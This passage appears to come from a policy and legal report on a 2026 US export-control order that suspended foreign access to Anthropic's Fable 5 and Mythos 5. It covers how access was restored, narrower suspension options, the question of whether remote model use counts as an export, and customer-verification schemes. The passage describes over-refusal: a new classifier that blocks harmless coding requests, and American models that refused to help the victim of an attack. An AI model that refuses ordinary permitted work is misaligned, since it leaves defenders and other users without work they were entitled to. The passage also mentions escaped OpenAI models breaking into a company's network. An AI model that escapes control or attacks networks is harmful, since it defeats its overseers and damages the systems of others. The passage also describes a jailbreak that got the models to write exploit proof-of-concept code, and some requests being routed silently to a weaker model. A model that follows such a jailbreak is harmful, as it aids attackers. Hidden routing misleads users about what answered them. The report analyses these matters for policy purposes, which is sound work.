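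Many security professionals agreed. On Sunday 14 June a group led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, sent an open letter to Lutnick and to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Its title was "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections" (SC Media, *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*). Reuters counted more than 80 signatories at first, and by Tuesday there were nearly 150. They included executives from Nvidia, Adobe and Google.

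The letter argued that programmers and security teams need these models to find and fix flaws in their own systems, and that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" with no real risk to justify it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*.

Stamos also worried about the precedent. People familiar with Amazon's concerns told Axios that these centred on Fable's ability to write a "proof of concept", a short program that shows a flaw is real (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). Security teams routinely write these programs, partly to decide what to patch. If a provider can lose its whole market because a model does this, the safest course is to remove the ability, and defenders would lose it along with attackers. Many of the signatories work for companies that sell or depend on AI tools,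 so they had commercial reasons to want Fable back, but they are also among the people who would have to deal with the damage if a model helped attackers.

### How access came back

Anthropic flew senior engineers to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks had reached an impasse. The talks later resumed, and on 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes much of it. Under the letter, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to the organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees or its own foreign employees. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place.

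The annex covered more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). A Canadian engineer at a New York bank in the annex could therefore use Mythos 5 again, while an American engineer at the Toronto bank could not. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed, so a bank planning months of security work had little assurance that its access would last.

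Mythos 5 has weaker safeguards than Fable 5 but came back first because its customers were a hundred institutions, and officials could read the list and decide which ones they trusted. They could not do that with the general public, who used Fable 5, so that model's return depended on better filters.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him referring to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by them. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July through Anthropic's own services, and through the big cloud platforms soon after. Mythos 5 no longer required a licence either, but as of 30 June Anthropic had restored it only to US organisations and was still "coordinating" with the government over access for foreign Glasswing partners.

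Before the reinstatement, Anthropic trained a new classifier that now blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. Fable 5 tells the user when this happens. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Moussouris had predicted this in June, when she wrote that no fix would leave the model equally useful to defenders. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days of the model's return, some users complained that it performed worse.

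Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. Lutnick's second letter mentions a commitment to work together on "protocols and standards and releases" but gives no details. Since the department published no conditions, other companies cannot tell whether the classifier or the promises mattered more. According to press reports in June, officials demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass. They settled for a fix to one known technique, which is about what Anthropic had said was possible.

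### Narrower ways to suspend

The June order first applied to one category of people but ended in a shutdown for everyone. Providers and governments also have narrower options, which fail in different ways. In this table, the times for blocking a capability and for a total shutdown come from the June case, and the other times are estimates.

| What is suspended | Speed | Likely error | Harm to bystanders |
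|---|---|---|---|
| One account | Minutes, once the provider spots it | The user opens another account | Almost none |
| One institution | Hours or days | The suspicion is wrong | The institution's staff and customers |
| One country | Hours, if based on location | Misses foreign subsidiaries and disguised connections | Every lawful user in that country |
| One capability | About two weeks for the new classifier | Blocks harmless requests and misses some harmful ones | Programmers and defenders everywhere |
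| The strong model, with a weaker one answering | Seconds, if the filter already exists | The same errors as the filter | Worse answers, but work continues |
| The whole model | Under five hours | Lets nobody through, but treats every user as a danger | Everyone |

Which response makes sense depends on whether the danger lies in a particular user or in something the model will do for anyone. Closing an account stops a known criminal but does little about a jailbreak, because the next person can type the same words. The June order confused the two by restricting foreigners in response to a jailbreak that worked for anyone. As written, it would have left American criminals free to use the jailbreak. Only Anthropic's inability to tell American users from foreign ones prevented this.

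In the South Korean case, only one institution lost access. Several weeks before the order, the US government asked Anthropic to cut off a global telecommunications company's access to Mythos, and Anthropic quickly did so, according to a source close to Anthropic. Press reports identified the telecommunications company as SK Telecom, which said there was "no basis" for considering it linked with China. Officials have not published their evidence, so SK Telecom may be an innocent company that lost a valuable tool. Suspending a single institution limits the damage from a mistake, but that institution still needs a way to show that a mistake has occurred.

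Blocking a country is the obvious way to keep out its intelligence service, but the service can easily get around the block through a subsidiary elsewhere or with ordinary software that disguises where a connection comes from. A hospital or bank in the blocked country has no such subsidiary and loses access to the model.

Falling back to a weaker model was probably the best option available on 12 June for dealing with the jailbreak. Fable 5 already sent suspicious requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to catch some requests that are likely to be harmless, and it can widen this margin. The government could have asked it to send every request involving software flaws to Opus 4.8 until a better classifier was ready. Lawyers and accountants would hardly have noticed the change. A crude filter that catches almost anything about security is harder to evade than a precise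 one, and the two sides could have tested it over a weekend, since officials might have seen no reason to trust a wider version of a filter that had just failed.

Such a filter hurts defenders most. In July, after escaped OpenAI models broke into another company's network, the victim used a Chinese model for part of its investigation because American models kept refusing to help. Five Democratic senators described this in a U.S. Senate letter (2026) dated 3 August. Approved defenders therefore need an exemption from the filter, which means someone has to decide whom to approve.

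Users also need to know when a weaker model has taken over. Fable 5 at first made some of these switches silently, and after complaints Anthropic promised to tell users, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*. If the Toronto bank asked Fable 5 to check its payment code and Opus 4.8 answered without the bank knowing, the bank might conclude that the code was clean.

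### Speed, secrecy and the right to an answer

The administration had reasons to act fast. A jailbreak for a public model can spread online within hours, and an attacker who has used it to find a flaw still knows about the flaw after the provider fixes the model. An official told Axios, in *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), that the model had to stay locked, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own security. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes an official who called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours".

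An is-informed letter suits this kind of emergency because one department can send it alone. Kessler told Congress that the letter does not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications. Secrecy also has a purpose, because a detailed public explanation could teach others the jailbreak or reveal how American intelligence knows who is trying to get the model.

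None of this explains why the government gave Anthropic so little information. The company had to fix the problem, but says the government gave it only verbal evidence. Amazon had already given Anthropic the findings, so withholding the details protected nothing. Officials could have sent a confidential technical description with the order without delaying it.

Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, has made the most detailed proposal for a better response. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) calls on Congress to set up an independent review agency and match the remedy to the danger. For a narrow jailbreak, the agency could require a patch and monitoring. For a moderate increase in the risk of misuse, it could require narrower access and better logs. If users could bypass the safeguards on a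 highly dangerous ability, it could restrict access temporarily until the developer fixed them. An emergency order would be for acute threats to national security.

For a credible, acute threat, the agency would have 72 hours to check the claim and could then issue a temporary order. It would have to issue a written decision within 30 days, or the order would lapse. The developer could go to court. A 72-hour review starting with Jassy's call on Thursday 11 June would have ended on Sunday 14 June. By then the agency could have run the exploit on other models, as Anthropic later did, and Fable 5 might have needed only a patch.

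Rasser's process would not necessarily be quicker, though. A temporary order could stand for 30 days before anyone had to justify it in writing, and the actual controls ended after 18 days. Users would gain a narrower order and a reason for it. The risk is that a truly dangerous jailbreak stays open for three days. Rasser answers that the agency would already know the model from a pre-release review, so it would only have to check one specific claim. That depends on funding, and CAISI has about 30 staff and has received roughly $30 million in total since 2024. Rasser cites an estimate that a properly equipped centre would need $84 million a year.

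A graded system also needs criteria, and Anthropic has proposed scoring a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon jailbreak would score low on the first two. It would probably score high on the third, because it needed only a simple request. Anthropic's announcement did not explain how to combine the scores, but in a case like this one the method would determine whether the model stays available.

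In their letter, the senators ask for many of the same protections, including published standards, notice, a chance to present technical evidence, deadlines and an appeal. They also ask how officials will distinguish between an isolated jailbreak, a flaw the developer can fix and an ability that is unacceptable in itself. They accept that the government must be able to act quickly, and they allow it to put part of its answer in a classified annex. This seems fair, because the government can keep the evidence secret and still publish the rules for using it. Kessler was unenthusiastic about new rules and told the House committee that more regulation does not mean more national security.

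Anthropic has proposed that a judge in Washington decide whether the government can block a model, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). In October, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control.

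The June order would probably have failed this test. A few minor, already known flaws fall far short of the billion-dollar threshold, so the government would have had to argue from what Mythos might do if the safeguards failed completely, and show that this was imminent. Critics think the bar is too high. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. After the backlash, Anthropic said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

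The criticism has merit, because proof that a disaster is imminent may come too late to prevent it. A judge could instead apply a lower standard to a short, narrow restriction and a higher one to a long or worldwide shutdown. The test would also have to bind the Commerce Department when it uses export controls, or officials could avoid the judge by sending another letter.

These proposals give the right to appeal mainly to the developer. The senators ask how the government will avoid disrupting users in allied countries, but they do not propose letting those users contest a decision. If the Toronto bank lost access to Mythos again, it would depend on Anthropic to fight the order. Anthropic might prefer to settle with the US government, as it did in June, and get its American customers back first.

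## Does a foreigner's use of a model count as an export?

The order of 12 June treated foreign use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as an export. Since 2009, however, the US government had held that using software remotely is generally not an export. Commerce withdrew the order before a court decided which view was right. Foreign customers still need an answer, because if remote use is an export, Commerce can require a licence for it at very short notice.

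### How US export controls work

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises the president to control exports of goods, software and technology. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers these controls through the Export Administration Regulations. According to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026), the regulations can restrict an item because of its destination, user or purpose. But the item must be one the regulations cover, and someone must export it.

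Exporting normally means sending or taking an item out of the United States in any manner. If an American company ships a server to Paris, that is an export. If the buyer then sends the server on to Dubai, that is a reexport, and US law can still require a licence. If the buyer instead passes it to another company in Paris, that is an in-country transfer.

A deemed export is the release of technology or source code (the human-readable form of a program) to a foreign person inside the United States. The law treats the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For example, if a chip company in Boston shows a French engineer its confidential production methods, the law treats the company as having exported them to France.

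Most licence requirements apply to items on a published list, where each entry has a classification number and a technical description. Advanced AI chips, for example, are listed under 3A090. Part 744 of the regulations adds requirements aimed at dangerous users and uses, which can apply to items not on the list. Several sections of Part 744 let BIS impose a requirement by sending a company an "is-informed" letter, which takes effect as soon as the company receives it.

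Only the recipient has this duty. A competitor can go on selling an equally capable model abroad. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies.

BIS had used such letters fairly regularly before June, mainly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. The letters often preceded public restrictions, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). HSF Kramer reports that Nvidia received some in 2025. Those letters concerned physical goods and a limited set of buyers, whereas the Anthropic letter applied to an online service and to every foreigner in the world.

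### The provisions behind the June letter

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is section 744.22(b) of the regulations, which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a foreign military-intelligence service. The second is section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the 2018 Act, which allows interim controls on "emerging and foundational" technologies essential to national security.

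Section 744.22 applies to specified countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the letter covered all foreign persons. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would make possible. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for imposing a worldwide requirement on that basis.

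The government could answer that a Chinese intelligence service would hide its identity, perhaps by signing up through a company in France or Canada. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell such a company from a genuine one. This is a decent reason to go beyond the listed countries, but it doesn't justify covering a French employee whom Anthropic has known for years, or a Canadian bank that its own government supervises.

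The section on emerging technologies helps the government because it allows an interim control to take the form of a notice to a particular person. But the power to impose such controls applies to technologies that the government has identified through a process involving other departments and public notice. The four House members who wrote to Lutnick on 18 June asked whether Commerce had followed that process and, if not, what allowed the department to skip it (U.S. House of Representatives).

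Kessler, who runs BIS, confirmed in July that there had been no interagency review, S&P Global reported. The view that none was needed may be right for section 744.22, under which BIS has long sent letters on its own. It is unclear whether Commerce could also rely on the emerging-technology section without following the accompanying process.

### A prompt from Paris

Suppose a security engineer at a French bank in Paris pastes payment code into Fable 5 and asks it to find flaws. The request goes to a data centre in Virginia, where chips combine the text with the model's weights to compute an answer. The answer then goes back to Paris. At least four things in this exchange might count as the export.

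| Possible export | Does it reach Paris? | Position under US rules |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | No | No export, since they stay in Virginia |
| The answer as such | Yes | Ordinary text needs no licence |
| Technology in the answer | Sometimes | An export if the rules control that information |
| The service of running the model | The engineer gets the benefit of it | No export, on the view BIS has published since 2009 |

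Export law fits the weights best, because anyone who has them has the model, but the Paris engineer never receives them. Rozenshtein observes that a control on weights would mostly affect foreign nationals on Anthropic's staff who work with them directly. It could have kept some of the company's researchers away from the model just when officials wanted them to fix it.

The model's answer does leave the country, and it can contain controlled technology. The 2018 Act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, and the regulations use the stricter word "required". If the engineer asked how to produce a controlled missile part and the model supplied the method, the case for treating the answer as an export would be strong. Rozenshtein suggests that the same reasoning might apply to answers that help someone carry out a cyberattack.

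A request for flaws in the bank's own code is a harder case for the government. The regulations already control some technology for developing intrusion software, but they exempt exchanges for disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to incidents, because defenders have to share this information across borders. Much of what the Paris engineer wants would probably qualify for the exemption. An attacker who received a similar answer would not qualify, so the provider would have to know the purpose of the request as well as its content.

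The June letter did not take this route either. According to the Harvard Law Review, it required a licence for the two models themselves and did not specify particular answers or the controlled items that such answers might help someone build. The requirement covered a request for a French translation as much as a request for an exploit.

The remaining question is whether the service itself is an export. BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that supplying computing power over a network is not an export, and it took the same general approach in opinions of 2011 and 2014. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that a company could host software on a US server and let foreigners use it, as long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. The Paris engineer's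 session meets these conditions unless the answer itself contains controlled technology.

When a French student sends the same prompt from Boston, nothing leaves the United States. The government would have to call it a deemed export, which requires a release of technology or source code. If using the model from abroad means that Anthropic has sent it out of the country, the user's nationality should make no difference, and the rule would also need to cover an American who sends the prompt from Paris.

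### Is access a "release" of the model?

The letter's wording leaves some doubt about whether it covered remote use. It referred to "the sending or taking of the model out of the United States", and *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), finds it unclear whether this includes use by someone who never receives the weights. On a narrow reading, Anthropic could have let the Paris engineer keep using the model and restricted only those employees who handled the weights.

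The second letter, of 26 June, makes that reading unlikely. The organisations it exempts use Mythos 5 as a hosted service, so the letter would have had little purpose if remote use had needed no licence. Mayer Brown also reads the original letter as treating API access as a release.

The government's most promising legal argument concerns distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Someone who sends enough questions to Fable 5 can use the answers to build a model with some of its abilities. Anthropic itself has accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of doing this. Access to Fable 5 might then amount to a slow release of the technology inside it.

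Harvard Law Review finds two weaknesses in the argument that giving a foreigner access to a chatbot is a controlled release because the user could distill the model. First, BIS explained in a 2016 rule that merely having potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Second, the regulations exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though a skilled person can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code. If that possibility does not make sharing object code a controlled release, the possibility of distillation should not make access to a chatbot one.

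The comparison with object code is imperfect, because distillation may be much easier than reconstructing a large program and a copied model can be useful without matching the original. Still, the argument fits a customer who sends millions of carefully chosen requests far better than it fits an engineer who sends one. A rule against bulk extraction would deal with the danger without requiring everyone else to get a licence.

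The government's theory that a user receives a model by using it could also give Anthropic a defence, because the regulations exclude published software. Harvard Law Review calls this defence plausible. Fable 5's weights were never public, but under the government's theory the model had already been available to the general public for three days. The defence is far from certain, since Anthropic barred some countries and attached conditions to use. It would be weaker still for Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use.

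Early commentary made the order sound more legally secure than it was. Rozenshtein's 15 June article called the legal framework plausible, but it came out before the letter and also said it was "far from clear" that remote use of a model is an export. Harvard Law Review and Mayer Brown, which both had the letter's text, called the government's position novel. The order probably had a sound legal basis for foreign employees with access to weights, but it seems to have gone beyond the existing rules for the Paris engineer.

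Other laws are no better suited. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis of most US sanctions, covers many kinds of transaction, and sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But the act exempts "informational materials", which might include a model's answers, and it has no equivalent of the is-informed letter. An existing emergency order on communications technology is no more suitable, according to the Harvard Law Review, because it is meant to control imports.

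### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration had tried to control models more conventionally, by adding their weights to the export control list. In the administration's last week, BIS issued *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It created an entry on the list, 4E091, that covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations and exempted published weights. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would take about 116 days to perform that many operations.

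The rule also sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies, including France, Canada and Japan, could have bought advanced chips with few restrictions. Most other countries, including Singapore, would have faced limits on quantity, while China, Russia and others under a US arms embargo would have remained largely unable to buy them. American and allied companies could have kept controlled weights in most countries without an individual licence, but a company based in the middle tier would have needed one.

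None of this would have affected the Paris engineer, because the rule applied to a copy of the weights leaving the United States, and a customer who used the model through an API received no copy. The rule required more work in advance than the June letter did, but it gave developers a number they could check a model against before release.

BIS announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule. The announcement only "initiated" a rescission and told officials not to enforce the rule, according to an update to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months. Some accounts date the rescission too early. Rozenshtein wrote that President Trump had rescinded the rule immediately on returning to office, and Harvard Law Review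 gave May 2025 as the date.

This confused the companies that had to comply. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) describes guidance that BIS issued on 31 May 2026 because companies were asking whether an older chip restriction still applied. An entry for model weights was therefore still in the regulations, though unenforced, when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic twelve days later. The entry would not have covered remote users, and enforcing it would have meant reviving a rule that the administration had spent a year disowning.

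BIS formally repealed the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), stating that the rule "has never been enforced". According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the new rule kept a few provisions on chips but deleted 4E091. Developers now have no published threshold to tell them whether their next model will need an export licence.

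BIS could write a control-list entry for dangerous models. Mayer Brown suggests using 0Y521, a holding category for items that BIS wants to restrict before it has settled on a permanent classification. A public entry there would apply to every developer whose model met the description. But BIS would have to define a dangerous model in technical terms, and people could then criticise the definition or train models to fall just below its threshold.

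### Challenging an order

Companies that object to a federal decision usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges set aside arbitrary or poorly reasoned decisions. The 2018 export act exempts export-control decisions from most of that law. A company can still argue that Commerce violated the Constitution or acted entirely outside its powers, but judges rarely accept the second argument. The regulations also allow an appeal within the department to the head of BIS, but in June that was Kessler, who would have had to overrule a letter signed by his own superior.

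Anthropic's lawsuit over the Pentagon's supply-chain label received ordinary review, so the government had to submit the administrative record behind its decision. "The record is slim," the judge wrote in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A judge reviewing an export letter may never get to weigh the evidence.

A challenge is even harder because BIS does not publish its letters. A customer may learn that a service is no longer available without learning which law the government used. Even specialists had to guess in June. Just Security explained the power mainly in terms of weapons of mass destruction, but the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, relied on controls concerning military intelligence. At Kessler's hearing, the committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, complained that the government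 increasingly makes major policies through private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone.

The possibility of receiving a letter may also influence companies. Kessler told the same committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary review process in the June executive order. A company that delays a foreign release because of that remark would have no order to challenge in court.

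Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued on 23 June, is an American company with employees in Canada. It asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the order, and The Next Web (2026) reported that it also planned to seek an injunction. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), the company argued, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later. The government can now argue that the court has nothing left to decide, although the government could send a similar letter at any time.

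Legion also argued that Fable 5 and its answers are informational materials, an argument closely connected with free speech. The First Amendment protects the right to publish and receive information, and courts are especially suspicious of licence requirements because they stop communication before it happens. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student, challenged the government's export licence requirement for encryption software. A federal appeals court agreed in 1999 that the source code was protected speech. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a final decision.

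The government would reply that it was restricting what a model does, whatever ideas its answers express. Code that breaks into a bank is a tool as well as a text, and the encryption cases concerned programs that people had written themselves and wanted to share. The government could add that the letter did not prohibit any American from using Fable 5. This reply is strongest for working exploits and much weaker for the lawyers, students and translators who lost the model on the same evening, because their conversations had nothing to do with hacking.

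Foreign users could not make most of these arguments themselves. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. The Toronto bank would therefore need an American party, such as Anthropic or a customer like Legion, to bring the case, but Anthropic chose to negotiate.

### Bills on remote access

Congress has been considering whether to give BIS explicit power over remote use. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Its supporters said little about chatbots and were mainly worried about Chinese companies that rent American AI chips in other countries because they can't legally buy them.

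The House debate five months before the June order can now be read as evidence against the order. The bill's sponsor, Mike Lawler, said that export controls as written "do not apply to remote access of items", according to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Gabe Amo, who led for the Democrats, said more cautiously that the law did not "explicitly" cover remote access. Mayer Brown treats the bill as a sign that BIS lacks the power to control it. The bill isn't conclusive evidence, because Congress sometimes spells out a power that an agency already has, and a speech in 2026 can't settle what legislators meant in 2018.

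The House bill and its Senate companion would have very different effects on foreign users of American models. The House text covers any foreign person who accesses an item over a network from another location, if the Commerce Secretary determines that using the item could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. That would cover the Paris engineer and the Toronto bank, and probably the French student in Boston. The text the House passed is not limited to people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, although one cosponsor, Michael Baumgartner, described it that way on the floor.

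Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced the Senate version on 17 December 2025 (Office of Senator McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). This version does apply only to customers from listed countries, and it covers only rented infrastructure, where the customer gets raw computing power and runs its own software. IAPS wants to add managed services for training and running models, because a Chinese developer could use one of these instead. The Senate text would not cover a French bank using Fable 5, because the bank is not from a listed country and rents no infrastructure.

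IAPS also argues that Congress could use the bill to settle what BIS may do about access to models, so that officials no longer have to stretch existing powers to cover it. The House text does little of this. It requires Commerce to keep two congressional committees informed about planned regulations, but an is-informed letter is not a regulation. A future secretary could send another letter like the one in June, with better legal support and no clear duty to tell Congress beforehand.

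The Senate had not voted on the bill by 30 July 2026. Freshfields said that day that the bill had a meaningful chance of becoming law, perhaps as part of the annual defence bill. An earlier version, introduced in 2024, stalled in the Senate. If the current one does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

BIS acted on chips without waiting for Congress. Its rule of 19 November requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows the centre will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. The threshold is the computing power of roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. The rule applies when someone ships the chips or changes their use, so BIS did not have to declare that renting them is an export. Wiley Rein concludes that the rule narrows the old position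 on remote access but does not entirely overturn it.

The November rule does not affect the Paris engineer's use of Fable 5, but it does require a licence for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer belongs to an American company and the exporter files reports. A bank in Singapore that wants to run a frontier model on local machines may therefore find it easier to use an American company's data centre than to build its own.

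### European, British and Chinese powers

The European Union's export rules, in Regulation 2021/821, cover sending software or technology abroad electronically and making it available to people outside the Union. Like US law, they are clearer about sending a copy of a model abroad than about letting someone there use it. National governments issue the licences, and they can inform an exporter that an unlisted item needs one because of a suspected military use in an embargoed country or a link with weapons of mass destruction. So if officials were worried about a French company's model, the decision about a customer in Toronto would fall mainly to the French government. The AI Act's powers cover models on the European market, whoever made them.

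Britain has a similar system under its Export Control Act 2002, and the government can inform an exporter that an unlisted item needs a licence. Neither Britain nor the EU has a general equivalent of the American deemed export, so a London company can normally let a foreign employee in its office use its model without an export licence.

China's powers are at least as broad as the American ones. Its Export Control Law of 2020 applies when controlled items leave the country and when Chinese citizens or organisations supply them to foreigners. The government also keeps a list of technologies that need permission before export. Beijing could use these laws to restrict a hosted Chinese model or stop a company from publishing its next one, but it could not recall Kimi K3.1 Pro from foreigners who have already downloaded the weights.

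## How can a provider check who is using a model?

In December 2026 the Toronto bank could apply for Mythos 5.2 through a scheme that relaxes the cyber safeguards for users who pass a check. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers. Defense Access is for people who find flaws and respond to attacks, and individual researchers with a paid account can apply. Red Team Access is for organisations whose staff break into systems with the owner's permission. Specialized Access covers tests on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government. Anthropic thinks Defense Access suits most operators of critical infrastructure, so the bank would probably start there. The company aims to decide within two days.

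OpenAI runs a similar scheme called Daybreak. Individuals can apply for the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, but only organisations can apply for Daybreak Red, and access to the strongest cyber model requires a further approval. Both companies have borrowed from the know-your-customer (KYC) checks that banks run on their clients.

### Identity documents

The bank's administrator photographs a passport, driving licence or national identity card and may have to take a live selfie. A contractor named Persona handles the check. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, anyone applying for an organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. If these checks succeed, Anthropic learns that the company exists and that a real person is applying for it.

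A provider that verifies a person's identity does not learn what that person intends. A criminal with a genuine passport and no record passes easily, and so does an honest employee whose account someone later steals. OpenAI tries to prevent such thefts by requiring individual members to register a physical security key, so that no one can get in with a stolen password alone. Existing members had until 1 October 2026 to comply.

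### Lists and owners

The US government publishes lists of people and organisations that American companies may not supply, or may supply only with a licence. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) recommends that chip exporters check high-risk customers against five of these lists, including the sanctions lists and the Military End-User List. Software can do this cheaply. A match means that the customer, or someone with the same name, is on a list. The check will miss a company registered too recently to be listed.

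Ownership checks are meant to catch that new company by looking at who owns or controls it. Anthropic justified its September 2025 ownership rule by arguing that the law in places like China can force companies to share data or help intelligence services, wherever their subsidiaries operate. The rule applies to any organisation controlled from such places, and ownership above 50% is only one example of that control. Suppose a Chinese company holds 45% of a Toronto payments firm and thousands of small investors hold the rest. The Chinese company may well control the firm, but a check that looks only for majority owners would miss this.

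It is hard to tell from outside who controls a company. Avellar and Grunewald want exporters to collect a company's full ownership structure, including the people who ultimately benefit, and check it against specialised databases. They rate such checks as moderately effective, because a well-hidden owner will not appear in a database with old or missing records. Anthropic's public checklist for applicants includes no ownership chart. Anthropic may look up the owners itself, but it did not explain how when it announced the rule.

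### Purpose and security

Applicants to both companies describe the security work they want to do. Anyone can write a good description, so Anthropic also wants Red Team Access applicants to provide evidence it can check independently. For example, a testing firm can show that it was publicly credited with discovering a software flaw. A small firm without such credentials needs to have existed for a year, employ at least two certified testers, and supply a redacted contract, report or client reference.

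This evidence shows that the applicant does security work for a living. But illegal attacks take the same skills, and an applicant with a good record may still intend to misuse the model. Avellar and Grunewald give a low rating to the comparable check for chips, in which the seller compares a customer's declared use with its line of business.

Anthropic asks about the bank's own security because a thief can avoid vetting by taking over an account that has passed it. For Defense Access, the bank must declare that it uses multi-factor authentication and replaces its API keys at least every seven days. For Red Team Access, it must also declare that it runs background checks on staff and controls outgoing network traffic. Anthropic can see how old a key is, but it has to take the bank's word on background checks. It lets in-house red teams use an auditor's certificate as proof of a security programme,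 which is better evidence than a declaration but can't show what has changed since the audit.

### The people and software behind an approved account

Once Anthropic has approved the bank, the bank's administrator decides who gets access. Defense Access has no default limit on users, and the administrator can add people without a new application. If the administrator adds 400 programmers, Anthropic may have checked only one person's identity.

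The higher tiers are stricter. Red Team Access allows up to 75 users and Specialized Access up to 25, and the administrator can add only members of the team named in the application. But an in-house red team's application gives the team's name, its leader and an approximate headcount, so Anthropic still depends on the bank to know who the other members are.

OpenAI has the same gap. It introduced identity checks for API customers in 2025, but these verified the organisation and not each user, according to an analyst in IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025). OpenAI now handles this by contract. Customers may give access only to their own personnel who need it, and are responsible for all activity under their credentials.

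Anthropic wants outside testers to apply in their own firm's name, and a firm that does security work for clients needs a second approval. Under the usual form of that approval, the firm's staff review the finished work before clients receive it, and clients never prompt the model themselves. Japanese banks rely on IT vendors for much of this work, so they would often need a vendor that has also passed the check.

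A software agent identifies itself with a credential from the customer, and anyone who copies that credential can use it. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will no longer accept long-lived API keys for Defense Access. It recommends a system in which the customer's own computers verify a program's identity and issue it a short-lived credential. The customer can then trace a request to a particular program, but Anthropic still can't see who told the program to make it.

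### Monitoring after access begins

Monitoring can catch some of the people the earlier checks miss, because it tracks what they do. If an account at a bank starts probing a hospital's network, the provider has reason to ask questions, even if the bank's paperwork was in order. By default, Anthropic requires that a person be able to review what its automated systems flag. Amazon's Bedrock platform does not yet support this, so most customers there cannot join the programme.

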